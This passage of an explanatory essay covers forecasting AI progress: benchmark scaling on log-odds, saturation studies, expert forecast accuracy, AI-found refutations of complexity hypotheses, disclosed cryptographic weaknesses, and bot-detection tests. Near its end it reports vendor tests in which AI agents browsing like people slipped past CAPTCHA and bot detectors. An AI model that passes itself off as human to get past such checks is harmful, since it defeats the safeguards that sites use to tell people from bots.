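Percentages are an awkward scale for forecasting because a score can't go below 0 or above 100, so progress usually looks slow near both ends and fast in the middle. Log-odds avoid this problem. If a model passes a share *p* of tasks, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are

L = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 5 percent has −2.94, and 95 percent has +2.94. If all the tasks are about equally hard and ability rises steadily on this scale, the log-odds rise by the same amount each year, so the odds grow by a constant factor.

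If the best model scores 5 percent one year and 20 percent the next, the odds of success have risen from 1/19 to 1/4, a factor of 4.75. The table applies the same factor each year and compares the result with a straight line that adds 15 percentage points a year.

| Year | Odds | Log-odds | Score if log-odds rise steadily | Score if percentages rise steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −2.94 | 5% | 5% |
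| 1 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.19 | 0.17 | 54% | 35% |
| 3 | 5.64 | 1.73 | 85% | 50% |
| 4 | 26.8 | 3.29 | 96% | 65% |

Anyone who drew a straight line through the first two percentages would expect 85 percent in the sixth year instead of the third.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) already has a scale of this kind. It gives each agent an Elo rating as well as a success rate. In the Elo system, which is also used in chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The index sets human professionals at 1,000. On that scale, a success rate of 2.5 percent puts an agent about 640 points below the professionals, and 41.3 percent puts it about 60 points below. Another year of the same progress in Elo points would bring the success rate to about 95 percent, whereas a straight line through the percentages gives 80.

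Neither forecast deserves much confidence, because a line can be drawn through any two points, and the first point here rests on about six successful projects. The true rate in 2025 could therefore plausibly have been anywhere from 1.2 to 5.6 percent, a range as wide in log-odds as the step from 5 to 20 percent. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) similarly recommends disregarding scores below 5 percent on that benchmark, because models can get a few tasks right by luck or with crude tricks.

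The method also fails when the source of progress changes. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), pointed out that scores on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to rise from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o. If we replace the 0 with 1 percent, because zero has no log-odds, the trend reaches about 21 percent in 2028. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent before the end of 2024, because its developers had found a way to make a model reason at length before it answers. On ARC-AGI-3, the best scores were 0.5 percent in March 2026 and 0.43 percent in May, and a trend through those two points would not have predicted the score of 62.7 percent in September.

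Other failures come from the test itself. If some of the official answers are wrong, the ceiling is below 100 percent, and a forecast that ignores this will be too high as scores approach the ceiling. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, as freelance projects do, models may quickly finish the easy ones and then stall. A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the square of the player's efficiency rather than just the share of tasks passed, so the logic behind log-odds applies to it only loosely.

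Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index, so the ceiling of any one benchmark matters less. The pace of progress on the index can still change, however. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

### How common saturation is

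The benchmarks above are famous partly because models overtook them so quickly, so they may not be typical. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, most of which they took from AI developers' own reports and from highly cited papers. For each one, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They divided the gap by its standard error, the amount by which such a gap would typically vary by chance, and turned the result into an index between 0 and 1:

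R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and index = exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means the gap between the top models is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues adjust for test size. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of *n* questions as though it had only √*n*. If a test has 2,500 questions and the top models score about 90 percent and differ by three points, its effective size is 50 and its index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With all 2,500 questions counted, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the ranking hardly changed.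 So their study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

The index also does not measure how close the top score is to 100 percent. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 at release, from 0.1 to 0.5 percent on 55 games, would give an index of about 0.98, although the models had solved almost nothing. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and warn that a new kind of model can end it, as happened with ARC-AGI-3 a few months later.

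Age and size were the properties most consistently associated with saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those over five years old, but chance could explain that difference. Larger tests were less prone to saturation, partly because the formula gives them a smaller standard error. Requiring models to write out their answers instead of choosing from a list made no clear difference.

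Keeping the test questions secret didn't seem to help either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to show that secrecy is useless. Benchmarks that experts put together held up better than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues gave ARC-AGI as an example, but evidence of durability can quickly go out of date, as it did in this case.

### How a benchmark differs from a CAPTCHA

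Unlike a spammer who passes 1 percent of a site's challenges, a developer gains nothing when a model passes 1 percent of a benchmark, so a benchmark at that stage still has nearly all of its useful life ahead. Benchmarks also have no equivalent of the paid solving services, because human results are the standard of comparison and secretly hiring experts to take the exam would reveal nothing about a model.

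Benchmarks also record failure better than CAPTCHAs do. The ARC Prize contests of 2026 drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams, according to Faisal. Leaderboards list low scores as well as high ones, so a forecaster can see how long models went without improving, which is rarely possible with a CAPTCHA.

A CAPTCHA generator can make a new picture for every visitor, while a benchmark normally reuses the same tasks, so its questions and answers may end up in a model's training data. Developers can also train a model on imitations of those tasks. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes how they could have a model invent similar tasks, solve them and learn from the solutions that a program confirms as correct, for millions of tasks if necessary.

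The foundation suspects that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the first two versions of ARC-AGI. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it supplied grids of plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to green and magenta and matched them to the right numbers. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much that raised the score.

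CaptchaMind learned from generated puzzles. Its skill is narrow, but that does not make sites that use such puzzles any safer. A benchmark score, however, matters only as evidence of a wider ability, so training on imitations of the benchmark's tasks can make a high score almost worthless.

Designers have responded by hiding more of the test. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private. The third version of ARC-AGI has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which the foundation designed to be harder and different in kind. This makes GPT-6 Astra's result harder to explain by memory alone, although the model could still have practised on games of the same general type.

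### What a high score shows

The designers of these benchmarks claim less for them than the names suggest. Phan and colleagues write that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert performance on questions with definite answers, but not the ability to do independent research. ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra an artificial general intelligence (the "AGI" in its benchmark's name), because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a same-day response to the result, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but predicted that it would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

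Epoch AI looked for such a gap in its own work. It gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard it applies to human work. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models averaged 65 percent. The following month, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the employee standard on any task. The models often reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and failed to pick out the most important findings.

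GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent in November and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. The index therefore did not reflect a difference that an employer would care about. Hong and colleagues suggest three reasons for such gaps: designers calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI instead of people, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

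This evidence comes from one organisation, Epoch, which does an unusual kind of work and whose own staff set the standard. The rule is also strict, since work that meets 82 percent of the requirements can still fall short of what Epoch expects from an employee. "None on any task" therefore makes the models sound further from that standard than their averages do. As with any low score, this result doesn't show how long the gap will last.

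The high scores did reflect abilities that matter outside the benchmark. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees the abilities its games require, such as setting goals and planning, in the year's mathematical breakthroughs, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The models did worse at research planning and graphic design, which, unlike games and proofs, have no definite standard of success that a computer can check. Fable 5.2 scored 81 percent on ARC-AGI-3 under standard conditions, but evaluators accepted its work on only 41 percent of the freelance projects.

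## How CAPTCHA forecasts compare with other expert forecasts of AI

Only two CAPTCHA forecasts included a number or a date, which is too few to show whether experts tend to underestimate AI. Since 2016, researchers have asked thousands of specialists and trained forecasters when AI would reach various milestones, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. In language and mathematics, the largest errors were underestimates of AI progress, but some forecasts about robots and machine vision were too optimistic.

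### How to score a forecast

Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. If a well-calibrated person is 99 percent sure of each of 100 statements, about one of them will be false. In experiments described on the blog Slate Star Codex, people who said they were 99 percent sure were wrong about 20 percent of the time. People who put their chance of error at one in 100,000 were wrong 15 percent of the time.

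Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. If attackers break 40 percent of new CAPTCHAs within a year, someone who says "40 percent" about every CAPTCHA is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a strong test from a weak one. The Brier score also rewards telling them apart. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

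where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90 percent to an event that happens and 30 percent to one that doesn't. The differences are 0.1 and 0.3, their squares are 0.01 and 0.09, and the Brier score is 0.05. Saying 50 percent both times would have scored 0.25.

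Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe is correct. If someone believes an event has probability q but reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q.

Most CAPTCHA forecasts can't be scored this way because they contain no probability. Von Ahn qualified his ten-year forecast of 2012 only with the word "probably". The penalty is 0.36 if that meant 60 percent and 0.90 if it meant 95 percent. The 60 percent in the Asirra poll can't be used either, because it was the accuracy that experts thought a program could reach, and nobody recorded how sure they were. Forecasts with phrases such as "many years" also lack a deadline, so there is no date on which to score the outcome as 0 or 1.

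### What machine-learning researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts has run several surveys of people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. Grace and colleagues reported the 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The table gives the year by which each outcome has a 50 percent probability, according to the combined answers.

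| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' date for "every task" moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, despite rapid progress in AI. It then moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which made that progress obvious, came out between those two surveys.

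The wording of the question mattered even more. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet in 2023 respondents' forecast dates for the two were 69 years apart. Their answers also implied later dates when they were asked how likely a milestone was by a given year than when they were asked for the year in which it would reach a given probability. A single date from such a survey therefore depends on the wording of the question as well as the respondents' knowledge.

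Nobody can score these long-range answers yet, but the 2016 survey also covered narrower tasks. The median respondent expected AI to write good high-school history essays by about 2026, and chatbots could do so by 2023. The median respondent also expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, by about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. Progress was slower than expected in robotics, where respondents thought a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then.

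These dates are medians, so half of the milestones would arrive early even if the group were perfectly calibrated. One early arrival is weak evidence of poor forecasting, although a 25-year error on the Putnam is hard to attribute to chance.

### A benchmark contest and a tournament

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged a prize contest on the prediction platform Hypermind to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks in June 2022. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, forecasters expected 12.7 percent, and the best model scored 50.3 percent. Converted to odds, the actual score was seven times the forecast. The forecasters were also too low on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, but only by a factor of about 1.6.

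The forecasters did well on the other two benchmarks, which tested vision. Their forecast for recognising actions in short videos was slightly too low. For recognising pictures that an attacker has subtly altered to fool the program, they expected 70.4 percent and the best system reached 66.6 percent. Three of the four forecasts were fairly close, so the MATH result alone would give too poor an impression of the forecasters' accuracy.

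A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, as well as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved by mid-2025.

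The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

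If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the averages give a Brier score of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the specialists. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions.

These results count more heavily against the forecasters if the four forecasts were separate mistakes. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a probability of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' about one in 500. But all four depended on how fast language models would improve. If one surprise caused all of them, the probability could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the specialists. That would still be embarrassing for the superforecasters, but it would not be extraordinary for the specialists.

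### Milestones that came late

Experts have also made the opposite error of predicting AI progress too early. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after that deadline. Blum, one of the inventors of the CAPTCHA, cited chess as evidence that AI eventually solves every such problem, but chess also shows that a solution can take decades longer than experts predict.

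| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Progress compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1958) | By 1968 | 1997 | Slower |
| Folding laundry (AI Impacts, 2016) | About 2022 | Later than 2022 | Slower |
| High-school essays (AI Impacts, 2016) | About 2026 | By 2023 | Faster |
| Putnam competition (AI Impacts, 2016) | About 2050 | 2025 | Faster |
| MATH (Steinhardt's contest, 2021) | 12.7% | 50.3% | Faster |
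| MMLU (Steinhardt's contest, 2021) | 57.1% | 67.5% | Faster |
| Actions in videos (Steinhardt's contest, 2021) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly faster |
| Altered pictures (Steinhardt's contest, 2021) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Slower |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold (tournament, 2022) | Unlikely by 2025 | July 2025 | Faster |

Progress was faster than forecast in six of the nine cases. If forecasts were equally likely to be too slow or too fast, six or more of the nine would be too slow about a quarter of the time. Adding the tournament's other three benchmarks raises the count to nine of 12, and nine or more would be too slow about 7 percent of the time, but this counts MATH and MMLU twice. The list also isn't a random sample, since people remember striking misses.

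The large underestimates were all about language or mathematics, and all for dates after 2020. The CAPTCHA forecasts were about vision, where Steinhardt's forecasters made only small errors in 2021, one overestimate and one underestimate. So although von Ahn and the Asirra experts underestimated AI, as later forecasters did in mathematics, their errors don't show that experts always underestimate it by a similar amount.

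### Specialists, superforecasters and simple rules

The specialists did better than the superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions but worse on two climate questions, so the results are mixed evidence that people who know a field can see progress coming. The average cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the specialists' was 0.60 million.

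In both AI and climate, the specialists expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did. The faster forecasts were more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate. Over all the resolved questions in their own fields, specialists were about as accurate as superforecasters, and the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. CAPTCHA designers therefore might not have gained much accuracy by replacing their computer vision experts with superforecasters.

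Asking a larger group might have helped more. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But a median hides the view of a lone expert who already knows how to do the task. In 2002, Malik's opinion of EZ-Gimpy was more useful than any group's median, since he went on to break it.

Individual specialists and superforecasters did not beat either of two mechanical rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The group medians may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but not better than the trend rule.

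Neither assuming no change nor extending a trend works well for CAPTCHAs. The no-change rule does badly because breaks were common. The seven tests with known dates lasted 1.9 years on average before a public break. If the rate of breaks was constant, an unbroken test had about a 41 percent chance of being broken in any given year. A forecaster who always gave that event a probability of zero would have an expected Brier score of 0.41, and one who always said 10 percent would score 0.34. Always saying 41 percent would score 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent, even though it uses a rate that nobody knew in advance. Extending a trend works only if the forecaster picks the right trend, and Baird picked the wrong one, commercial OCR.

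The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about long-term risks. A good record over three years therefore provides little guidance on whom to believe about 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and specialists at 9 percent. The criterion is clear, but it depends on one person's judgement, a narrower test than the expert agreement that von Ahn and his colleagues used to define a hard problem.

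The institute now also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to track experts' quantified beliefs every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize (LEAP's *Wave 2*, 2025). OpenAI has since published a computer-generated formal proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported updated answers to a question from the panel's first survey. Asking a standing panel the same question again makes it easier to tell whether forecasts changed because people changed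 their minds or because different people answered, which is a problem when comparing the AI Impacts surveys.

### Three hardness assumptions that failed in a month

Theoretical computer scientists also rely on assumptions that certain problems are hard, which they can't prove, and some of these assumptions had a far stronger consensus behind them than any CAPTCHA. One concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* ("OpenAI uses AI to refute a basic assumption that supported computer science for nearly 30 years"; 许, 2026) explains the puzzle using switches. Each rule on a list names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to determine whether some setting of all the switches satisfies every rule. Every extra switch doubles the number of settings, so ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and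 a few hundred switches have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Under ETH, a better algorithm could lower the exponent but not eliminate the exponential growth. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) adds that as clauses are allowed to contain more variables, no algorithm can stay much faster than trying all 2^n assignments. Theorists used both hypotheses to show that many other problems must be hard if they hold.

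They were highly confident. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, granted that SETH and similar assumptions might be false but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. In May 2025, *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* still described both hypotheses as "widely believed to hold".

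OpenAI's AI refuted ETH in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, as

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

Under ETH, the exponent must grow in proportion to n. Here the exponent is n multiplied by log log n / √log n, a factor that shrinks towards zero as n increases, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any constant c > 0. SETH implies ETH, so SETH fails too. Anthropic published its own algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies had their results checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

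Other conjectures besides ETH were affected. Two years earlier, Gasarch had explained in an unpublished note why he believed ETH and two similar conjectures. He quotes the note in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) and adds a fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely algorithms can approximate the best answers to certain problems.

| What Gasarch believed | Result in 2026 |
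|---|---|
| 3-SAT takes exponential time (ETH) | False |
| Finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about n² steps | False: n^1.9992 is enough |
| Finding the shortest paths between all points of a network takes about n³ steps | False: n^2.9995 is enough |
| The Unique Games Conjecture | True |

Gasarch scores himself "1-for-4". He gave no probabilities, so his Brier score depends on how sure he was. It would be 0.61 if he had been 90 percent sure of each belief, and 0.31 if he had been 60 percent sure. He based the first three beliefs on his own opinion and on the failure of many people to find faster algorithms, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. CAPTCHA designers had also treated past failures as evidence, in their case the failures of OCR software.

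In the talk *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Williams said he believed SETH was false and that this was the minority opinion. He also joked that his chances of being proved wrong in his lifetime were nil. He had spent years trying to refute it, and his failed attempts led to other important results. Like Malik with EZ-Gimpy, he doubted that a problem he had worked on himself was hard.

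### Forecasts about proofs

The theorists were also wrong about what AI would be able to do. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that computers were a long way from filling in the details of the informal proofs in one of his papers and verifying them. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine that AI models would find the proofs themselves in less than five years. He says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

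Gasarch had a similar experience with matrix multiplication. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI showed how to multiply two n-by-n matrices in roughly n^2.25 steps. He expected either that someone would soon improve on 2.25, or that no improvement would come for a while and he would start to suspect that 2.25 was optimal. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts that it never occurred to him that AI would prove it optimal, which it did in November.

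Other forecasts about proofs predicted them too early. The most famous open question in the field is whether P equals NP, meaning whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton and Regan, 2019) describes a 2010 *New Scientist* article that put the probability of an answer by 2024 at roughly 50 percent, based on only 18 solved conjectures. The question is still open, so the forecast's penalty is 0.25, which a 50 percent forecast receives whatever the outcome.

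Gasarch polled theorists three times on whether P equals NP. Hemaspaandra and Gasarch report in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* that 17 of 100 respondents in 2002 wrongly expected an answer by 2019. The share who believed that P and NP differ rose from 61 percent in 2002 to 83 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019, although Gasarch saw little or no progress towards a proof after 2012. A different answer format may explain part of the last rise, but he collected answers by email in both of the first two polls. Expert agreement can therefore grow without much new evidence, which is a problem for any definition of hardness that relies on such agreement.

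AI has also failed to solve many problems since then. In early October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 major open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given and that none of the results brought P versus NP closer to an answer. Like a list of broken CAPTCHAs, the list of 372 solutions includes only successes, but OpenAI also disclosed roughly how many problems the AI failed to solve.

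### How ETH differs from a CAPTCHA assumption

When programs learned to read EZ-Gimpy, Yahoo immediately had a problem, but the refutation of ETH has no such practical effect. The factor log log n / √log n shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants, it is about 0.97 for a million switches and falls to a half only at 2^256, a 78-digit number. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the details of the algorithm that it tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules, which is more than any computer could store.

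ETH describes how hard the worst cases become as puzzles grow without limit. A CAPTCHA's designer needs typical pictures of a fixed size to be hard today, and a program that reads one in a hundred can do damage. If ETH turned out to be false, all its practical consequences could therefore still hold. A website, however, can lose its protection before anyone solves the general problem, as Hotmail did.

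Computational Complexity points out that the failure of ETH removes support for the results that depended on it but doesn't make them false. The new algorithm doesn't help with problems such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because turning such a problem into 3-SAT requires too many extra switches. Theorists can also adopt a weaker assumption, such as Gasarch's suggestion that 3-SAT may still need more than 2^(n^c) steps for some c between 0 and 1. To replace a broken CAPTCHA, a designer has to find a new task that people can still do.

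Every CAPTCHA designer knew from the start that the task was possible, because the human brain does it, so the only uncertainty was when a machine would do it. By contrast, people had no proof that ETH was false until AI found one. Theorists thought of ETH as a timeless claim, so few of them had any reason to attach a date to it.

In both cases, defences that had held for years became much easier to defeat once somebody had shown that it was possible. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler refutations of ETH within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) gave another a month later. Simpler versions were needed because OpenAI's proof was hard to follow. Impagliazzo, who helped to check this proof that his own hypothesis was false, told 许 that the first version was completely unreadable. One respondent to Gasarch's 2019 poll had predicted that a neural network would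 settle P versus NP with a similar proof, which people could verify step by step without understanding why it was true.

### Cryptography in use

Von Ahn and colleagues compared CAPTCHAs with cryptography in their 2003 paper. They conceded that assuming an AI problem is hard was more questionable than assuming P ≠ NP, since many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually. But they thought it might be more reasonable than assuming factoring is hard, because someone might build a quantum computer. They also expected that people would one day be able to factor 1,024-bit numbers, and cited a design for a machine that would do it for about $10 million in materials.

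Factoring has so far stayed hard for longer than reading distorted text. Programs could read reCAPTCHA's hardest distorted text by 2013, while the largest number of the kind used in RSA encryption that had been publicly factored by 2020 had 829 binary digits. The designers were right that both problems would be hard only temporarily, but their doubts about factoring made the AI problems look safer by comparison than they were.

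The consensus about deployed cryptography weakened on 5 December 2026. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding the methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use. According to the Financial Times, the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a widely used system that relies on the difficulty of factoring 2,048-bit numbers.

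This is closer to a broken CAPTCHA than the refutation of ETH is, because it concerns systems that people use now. How close depends on details that the companies haven't published. A "weakness" can mean that an attack takes a thousandth of the expected time but is still far too slow to use, or that it works on an ordinary computer. Operators can counter the first kind with longer keys, an option that CAPTCHA designers never had, but the second kind forces them to replace the algorithm. Replacements already exist, and both companies plan to finish their own switch to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

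Switching to a new cipher protects only future messages. Anyone who has stored intercepted messages can decrypt them once there is a way to break the old cipher. A website that replaces its CAPTCHA doesn't have this problem, because it only needs to block future bots. A ten-year error in a forecast about CAPTCHAs leaves a website with ten years of spam, but the same error about a cipher can expose everything sent with it.

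In his 2022 article, Fortnow also made the more hopeful forecast that computers would deliver most of the benefits of P = NP without the loss of cryptography. On 4 November 2026, 31 days before the companies' announcement, he wrote that there was little left to do with P = NP "outside of breaking codes".

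## Proving that someone is human without a puzzle

A puzzle separates people from programs only while people are better at it. The methods now replacing puzzles rely on other evidence, such as a visitor's browsing history, a genuine phone, a government credential or an eye scan. These methods don't need a task that people can do and programs can't, but each still depends on an assumption about what AI will be able to do or how much attackers will be willing to pay.

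| Method | What the website receives | Who has to be trustworthy | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background scoring | A score or a pass | The company that collects the data | Programs will keep looking different from ordinary visitors |
| Device attestation | An anonymous token | The maker of the device | Running many genuine devices costs more than it earns |
| Personhood credential | Proof of a valid credential | The issuer | AI can't pass as a person offline or break the cryptography, and few people sell their credentials |
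| Iris enrolment | Proof of a valid credential, or a badge on a video call | The operator of the scanner | Cameras can tell a living person from a synthetic one |
| Signed agents | The name of the agent's operator | The operator | Most honest operators will sign |

### Scoring visitors in the background

Google's reCAPTCHA version 3 gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, with scores near 1 meaning that the visitor is probably a person. The website decides what to do with the score, and Rijo reports that most sites use 0.5 as the cut-off. Such systems use cursor movements, scrolling, typing rhythm, browser and device type, and the reputation of the internet address. Google can also use its own cookies. Cloudflare's Turnstile relies more on checks of the browser itself.

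Sites adopted these systems mainly to spare their visitors trouble. When Cloudflare launched Turnstile in 2022, it said that switching to it had cut the company's own use of challenges by 91 percent and the average time a visitor spent on a challenge from 32 seconds to about one second. Ousat and colleagues found reCAPTCHA version 3 on two thirds of the sites that used a CAPTCHA service and Turnstile on only 5 percent. Google has since folded reCAPTCHA into a broader product called Google Cloud Fraud Defense.

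Visitors give up their data in exchange for the convenience, and they have little means of contesting a low score. They may not know they were scored, whereas someone who fails a puzzle can see what went wrong and try again.

The hardness assumption here is that programs can't look enough like ordinary visitors. AI agents challenge this assumption because they use real browsers to do things that people normally do, as *FP-Agent* (2026) explains. That study found that behaviour, rather than the browser's technical details, is critical to detecting them reliably. Ousat and colleagues argue that the difficulty is more basic, because an attacker can acquire any sign of trustworthiness that ordinary people can supply.

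### Five detection systems against three agents

In October 2026 the makers of Proof of Human, a detection product that monitors visitors' behavior, published a comparison of five detection systems, including their own. They ran three AI agents 20 times each. Turnstile detected none of the runs, hCaptcha detected 0 to 16 percent, depending on the agent, and reCAPTCHA version 3 detected 72 to 100 percent.

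The company had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the samples were small. The number of runs counted must have varied, because neither 16 nor 72 percent is possible with exactly 20 runs (72 percent would be 14.4 runs). With about 20 runs, a result of 72 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 47 to 90 percent, and a result of zero with a true rate of up to 17 percent. Chance therefore can't explain the difference between Turnstile and reCAPTCHA, but the percentages are only rough estimates.

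An earlier test by the same company, Roundtable, gave a very different result for reCAPTCHA. In that test, described in *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, version 3 failed to detect Operator, an agent from OpenAI. Google may have improved reCAPTCHA since then, or the agents may have presented themselves differently. Either way, a detection rate applies to one agent in one set-up at one time, much as a pass rate applied to one version of a text CAPTCHA.

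An earlier and larger comparison, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, describes its method in more detail. It tested each of five systems on 150 automated sessions, in which bots filled in forms, answered a survey, wrote a review or did a psychological experiment. A third of the bots were simple scripts, a third were tools that take over a person's browser, and a third were AI agents. Detection rates ranged from 33 to 87 percent, and Proof of Human scored highest. A system could score 33 percent by catching every script and nothing else, so the lowest-scoring system may have detected no AI agents.

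hCaptcha did much better in that comparison than in October, but the scoring favoured it. Roundtable counted a session as detected whenever hCaptcha showed a puzzle, unless the agent then solved it. Many agents refused to try, although most could easily solve the puzzles when they did.

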